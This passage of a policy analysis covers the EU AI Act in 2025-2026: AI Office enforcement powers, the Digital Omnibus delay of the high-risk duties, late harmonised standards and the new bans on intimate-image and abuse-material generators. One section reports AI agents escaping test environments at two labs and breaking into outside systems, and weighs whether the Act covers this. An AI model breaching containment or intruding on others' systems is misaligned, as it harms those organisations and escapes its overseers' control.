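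The same experts agreed much more about what would help. In the second round, 84 per cent rated sufficient resources for the AI Office and national authorities as important, and 78 per cent rated updates through delegated and implementing acts as important, but only 61 per cent said the same of a technology-neutral definition of AI. Another question found 80 per cent opposed to continued reliance on industry self-regulation, which in the survey included codes of practice. The experts answered a year before the code existed, and the panel is too small to settle the argument with Pagallo. But the results give some reason to focus less on the Act's wording and more on the people who apply it.

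### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office can now compel model providers to cooperate. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also fine a company just for refusing to answer a request for information. The procedural rules, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, entered into force on 10 August and cover technical access to models, the choice of outside experts and a company's right to respond. An earlier implementing act had set up the Scientific Panel, so the Commission has been able to add procedures even while the threshold had yet to be updated.

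The AI Office had more than 140 staff in 2026, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The panel adds 60 part-time advisers. In July, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, announced further capacity for evaluating models, but *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* gives 2027 as the target for having it working.

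The office nevertheless moved quickly. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the office's first formal requests to 24 August, three weeks after it gained its powers. The office also asked providers of models with systemic risk about their extra duties. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

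### The agents that got out of tests

In the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves) escaped test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic and broke into the systems of outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. Citing Euronews, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. The Scientific Panel contributed questions. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says the companies had to describe every case in which a model had breached containment, whether it affected the EU, and what they had changed since.

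Virkkunen maintained that the existing rules were adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Some lawyers doubted this because the Act largely exempts research. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis written before the incidents, distinguishes two exemptions. Article 2(6) covers models and systems built solely for scientific research, which the analysis reads narrowly. Article 2(8) covers "any research, testing or development activity" before a model or system reaches the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 51*, also excludes models that a company is still using for research or prototyping. These exemptions and the definition favour the companies if the escaped agents ran on unreleased models.

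Article 55 arguably covers incidents during internal testing, because it requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale or use. The November 2023 draft of that clause did not mention development, so lawmakers added it late and presumably intended it to have an effect. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports a similar view from people familiar with the Commission's plans, who said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The argument is strongest for a model that was already on sale when the test took place. For a model no customer had used, the Commission would have to explain why the duty applies despite an exemption for everything providers do before release.

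In Bennett Moses's terms, this is uncertainty about whether an old rule applies. The exemption made sense when a model under test could do little harm outside the laboratory. None of the quick devices can remove the exemption, because it is in Article 2, which a delegated act cannot change. The Commission could issue new guidelines that read it more narrowly, but a company facing a fine would probably challenge that reading in court. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a United Nations press release on the OpenAI incident, that the challenge for governance is moving from models to agents. The EU's chapter is about models, and Caputo warned in 2025 that this choice of word could become a liability.

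On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and might open them that month or in January. As of 6 December, it had not announced any. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

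## The 2025 calls to "stop the clock" and the delay of the high-risk rules

The duties for high-risk systems, the core of the 2021 proposal, were due to begin applying in August 2026, the month the AI Office sent its first formal requests to model providers. The EU postponed these duties in July 2026, about a year after companies and some governments began asking for a pause. Their best argument was that companies needed technical standards to comply, and those standards did not exist yet.

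### What the standards were for

The Act requires the small firm with the hiring tool to make it accurate enough for its purpose, but gives no method for measuring accuracy in a program that ranks applicants and sets no minimum level. Harmonised standards, which are European technical standards, fill in such details. A company that follows one can presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. A company may choose other methods, but then it has to convince the authorities that they are good enough. That is expensive for a small firm, and no firm can be sure of succeeding.

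CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, write these standards by consensus in a committee of companies, researchers, consumer groups and non-profits. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews each finished standard, and the presumption of conformity applies only once the standard is listed in the EU's Official Journal.

In May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, the Commission asked for standards in ten areas, from data quality to human oversight. It wanted them by April 2025, which would have given companies about 15 months to use them before August 2026. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) notes that the standards bodies reported "significant delays" in September 2024. The decision set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, only ten weeks away. Kroet had reported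 in April that the standards bodies expected to work into 2026, so the new deadline was unrealistic when it was set.

The standards bodies explained why the standards were late in a presentation to national officials, the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025). The standards were the first of their kind, consensus took time, and many of the experts were new to drafting standards. The first ones would arrive in the third or fourth quarter of 2026, probably after companies needed them. A month after the presentation, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced emergency measures. A small group would finish the six most delayed drafts, and a draft that did well in public consultation could skip the final vote.

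Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the adoption of the first standard, EN 18286, to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October. The standard was adopted almost 38 months after the Commission requested it, as long as the Act itself took from proposal to adoption. It covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises, documents and controls its work (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). It doesn't specify how accurate the small firm's rankings must be. The German standards institute DIN (2026) was still collecting comments on the draft risk management standard in November, and CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, the draft on logging, is due to be published on 30 May 2027.

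### The demand for a pause

Governments were the first to raise the idea of a delay. IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline* reports that Poland suggested a pause at a ministers' meeting in early June 2025, and that Czechia wanted a delay of at least two years. On 3 July, about 50 companies and business associations published a letter to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. Kroet (2025) reports in *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act* that they wanted a "two-year clock-stop" for the high-risk duties and the duties on general-purpose models, the latter of which were due to start a month later.

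RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act* lists Airbus, Lufthansa, Mistral and Personio, a maker of personnel software, among the signatories. They accepted the Act's principles but complained of unclear and overlapping rules. They argued that a pause would give companies time to implement the law and lawmakers time to simplify it. Late standards are a good reason to give companies more time, but not to give lawmakers time for simplification. They don't justify delaying the duties on models either, because the Commission had not requested any standards for those. A separate letter from small businesses, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Help Europe Lead in AI*, focused on the mismatch between the standards and the start date.

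The Commission refused the next day, but the refusal was less final than it sounded. In the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025), spokesperson Thomas Regnier said, "There is no stop the clock." He said Parliament and the Council had set the deadlines and the Commission had to enforce them. But the Commission can propose to change a law, and Regnier mentioned that a "simplification omnibus", a bill amending several digital laws together, was coming later in the year. A journalist also reminded him that Virkkunen had promised a decision on the pause within a month, depending on the standards, and he did not dispute this.

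On 9 July, more than 40 organisations replied with the 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025). They objected to industry using the late standards to argue for delaying the Act when, in their view, it was mainly responsible for the lateness. Companies sit on the standards committee, and the letter cites research on their influence there, but it offers no evidence that they slowed the work on purpose. The difficulty of the subject and the committee's inexperience could explain much of the standards' delay.

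### A delay tied to the standards

On 10 November 2025, Table.Media's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) reported that the Commission's draft left the AI timetable unchanged, but on 19 November the Commission proposed changing it. Caroli (2025), who had helped negotiate the Act on Parliament's side, described how the change would work that same day in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*.

1. The Commission would decide when standards and other support, such as guidance, were ready.
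2. The duties would then apply six months later to Annex III systems, such as hiring tools, and a year later to AI in regulated products.
3. Without such a decision, they would apply anyway from December 2027 and August 2028.

If the Commission had declared the standards ready on 1 March 2027, for example, the hiring tool would have come under the rules on 1 September, three months before the final date. Caroli objected that companies help write the standards, so a company that wanted more time would have a reason to slow them down. She was also surprised that a Commission decision could make a law apply early.

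Parliament and the Council dropped the first two steps and made the final dates fixed. The recitals of the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), don't directly explain this choice, but they stress legal certainty. A company can plan for a fixed date more easily than for a decision that might come at any time.

Lawmakers probably lost little by giving up the possibility of an early start. To bring the Annex III duties forward, the Commission would have had to decide before June 2027. The logging standard is not due until 30 May that year, and EN 18286 took three months after adoption to gain legal effect. An early start would have been possible only if the Commission had accepted guidance in place of missing standards.

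### The new timetable

The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties were due. Caroli had warned the previous November that a bill changing more than the dates might miss that deadline, and the old rules would then apply briefly. She thought a separate amendment changing only the dates could pass in a couple of months.

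| Duties | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 4 months |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged | None |

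The marking duty requires providers of generative AI to make its output recognisable as artificial. It began on time for new systems.

The EU therefore delayed the part of the Act designed in 2021 and let the part written largely after ChatGPT go ahead. This counts against the expectation that the late additions would be the weak point. The most likely reason is that the high-risk rules depend on standards, authorities in 27 countries and, for some systems, outside assessors, while the rules for models depend on one EU office and a code of practice, which experts drafted in about ten months. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, notes that the code gives no presumption of conformity, but it did give companies something to follow. The duties on models had also applied for more than three months when the Commission proposed the delay, so pausing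 them would have meant suspending rules already in force.

The omnibus did change some details of this regime. The AI Office's exclusive power to supervise AI systems now also covers systems whose provider belongs to the same company group as the model's developer. The Commission can no longer approve codes of practice by implementing act, so the 2025 code cannot gain general validity that way.

### Why the EU postponed the high-risk rules

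In recital 2, lawmakers say that delays in preparing standards and naming national authorities made compliance more burdensome than expected. The facts support them. Companies could not have relied on any harmonised standard on 2 August 2026. Kroet quotes Hanane Taidi of the TIC Council, which represents inspection firms, as saying that many member states had missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their authorities. Without those authorities, countries cannot approve the assessors that some systems need.

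Caroli thinks the missing authorities mattered more than the missing standards, because the law requires enforcement but leaves the standards voluntary. She is right about the law, but the missing standards were the larger practical problem for the small firm with the hiring tool, because it assesses its own product and needs no outside assessor.

Late standards also help explain why the Commission changed its mind. At the July briefing, a journalist said the standards were expected in summer 2026. By October, the standards bodies were aiming for the last quarter, after the duties were due to begin. But late standards can't explain everything lawmakers postponed. The Commission had requested standards for technical requirements, quality management and conformity assessment. Parliament and the Council also delayed duties on organisations that use high-risk systems. One of these duties, which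 no requested standard covers, requires public bodies to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights.

Business pressure probably explains the omnibus's other changes better than it explains the delay. The omnibus softened the duty to make staff competent in AI. It reduced the information that providers must register when they decide that a system listed in Annex III is not high-risk, a registration the Commission had wanted to abolish. It also moved AI in machinery from the Act's direct requirements to the law on machinery. These changes have little to do with late standards, and lawmakers justified several provisions as help for smaller companies or as a way to improve competitiveness. Yet the companies behind the July letter got a delay of 12 or 16 months instead of the 24 they wanted, and no pause in the rules for models. The missing standards seem to have given their campaign an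 argument that reluctant governments could accept.

A third explanation is that lawmakers wrote the rules too early. In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the Act's main faults are in its design, so postponing the deadlines won't fix them. The same standards have to serve hospitals, police forces and schools, but a standard that works in one sector may be almost meaningless in another. Companies may still be waiting at the end of 2027 for standards that were missing in 2026.

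This is partly true. Lawmakers chose a start date before anyone knew how long experts would take to agree on methods for testing these systems, and the Commission ordered the standards while the text was still changing. But the law was ahead of the technical practice it relied on, which is nearly the reverse of the pacing problem. Lawmakers were also not rewriting main requirements that new AI had made obsolete.

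The delay could still make the high-risk rules outdated. On the day of the proposal, Virkkunen repeated that AI moves too quickly for regulators. Caroli asked how, if so, anyone could know that the framework would still be relevant two years later. By December 2027, the design of the rules for hiring tools will be more than six and a half years old.

### Systems that may escape the duties

AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, which presents a joint analysis by nine organisations, objects to the delay because employers, police forces and public services already use AI in sensitive decisions. The delay leaves the people affected without the Act's safeguards for longer. The organisations also fear it will set a precedent for companies to treat the time before a law applies as a second chance to weaken it.

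The delay gives providers 16 more months to bring systems to market under an existing exemption. Under Article 111, high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start can stay there without meeting the new requirements, as long as their design doesn't change significantly. In recital 39, lawmakers clarified that one lawful sale before the start date exempts every later unit of the same type and model. If the small firm first sells its hiring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling that version to other companies without carrying out the bias checks the Act requires, while a competitor that launches in January 2028 must meet every requirement first.

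Any significant change to a system ends its exemption, so software in active development is unlikely to stay exempt for long. But the rule also gives providers a reason to leave a flawed system unchanged, and it is not yet clear which changes authorities will count as significant.

Supporters have a better argument for the delay itself. Lawmakers warned in recital 40 that keeping the original date would have raised costs significantly, and that companies and authorities need common guidance for the rules to work the same way across the EU. Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, reported support from the banking industry. Raposo criticises the omnibus but doubts that uncertain rules protect fundamental rights, because such rules favour whoever has the most lawyers. Data protection law still covers the personal data in hiring software during the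 delay.

This argument is persuasive for the months after August 2026, when companies would have had at most one standard and some countries would have had no authority to supervise them. It is less persuasive for late 2027, unless governments and the standards bodies use the extra time. Recital 40 says the Commission should have the necessary support in place "in due time", but the new dates will apply even if it doesn't.

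### A new ban within eight months

The same amendment added two prohibitions, which have applied since 2 December 2026. They cover AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent, and systems that produce child sexual abuse material. In recital 10, lawmakers linked both prohibitions to "technological and societal developments" since they adopted the Act, including the widespread use of such systems.

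The ban as worded in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) covers the sale of systems meant to produce this material, and also of systems that produce it as a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and lack reasonable safeguards. A general image generator is therefore banned if users can reliably get such pictures from it without significant technical changes and its provider has done too little to stop them. The provider cannot avoid the ban by stating a harmless purpose, or by stating none. Users break the rule only if they use a system in order to make such material.

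The amendment took about eight months from proposal to law, compared with more than three years for the original Act. Its two new prohibitions may have taken less time, since AlgorithmWatch says lawmakers added them at the last minute. The comparison somewhat overstates how quickly the EU can legislate, because two prohibitions are easier to agree on than a whole Act, and they were in a bill that lawmakers urgently wanted to pass before August. AlgorithmWatch also complains that the omnibus had no proper impact assessment, and that the Act already provided for regular reviews of its list of bans.

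Raposo nevertheless calls the ban on intimate images a good rule that closes a real gap. The Commission could not have added it by delegated act, so Parliament and the Council had to make the update. They took eight months once they had a suitable bill before them, which doesn't include the time people had already been using AI to make such images.
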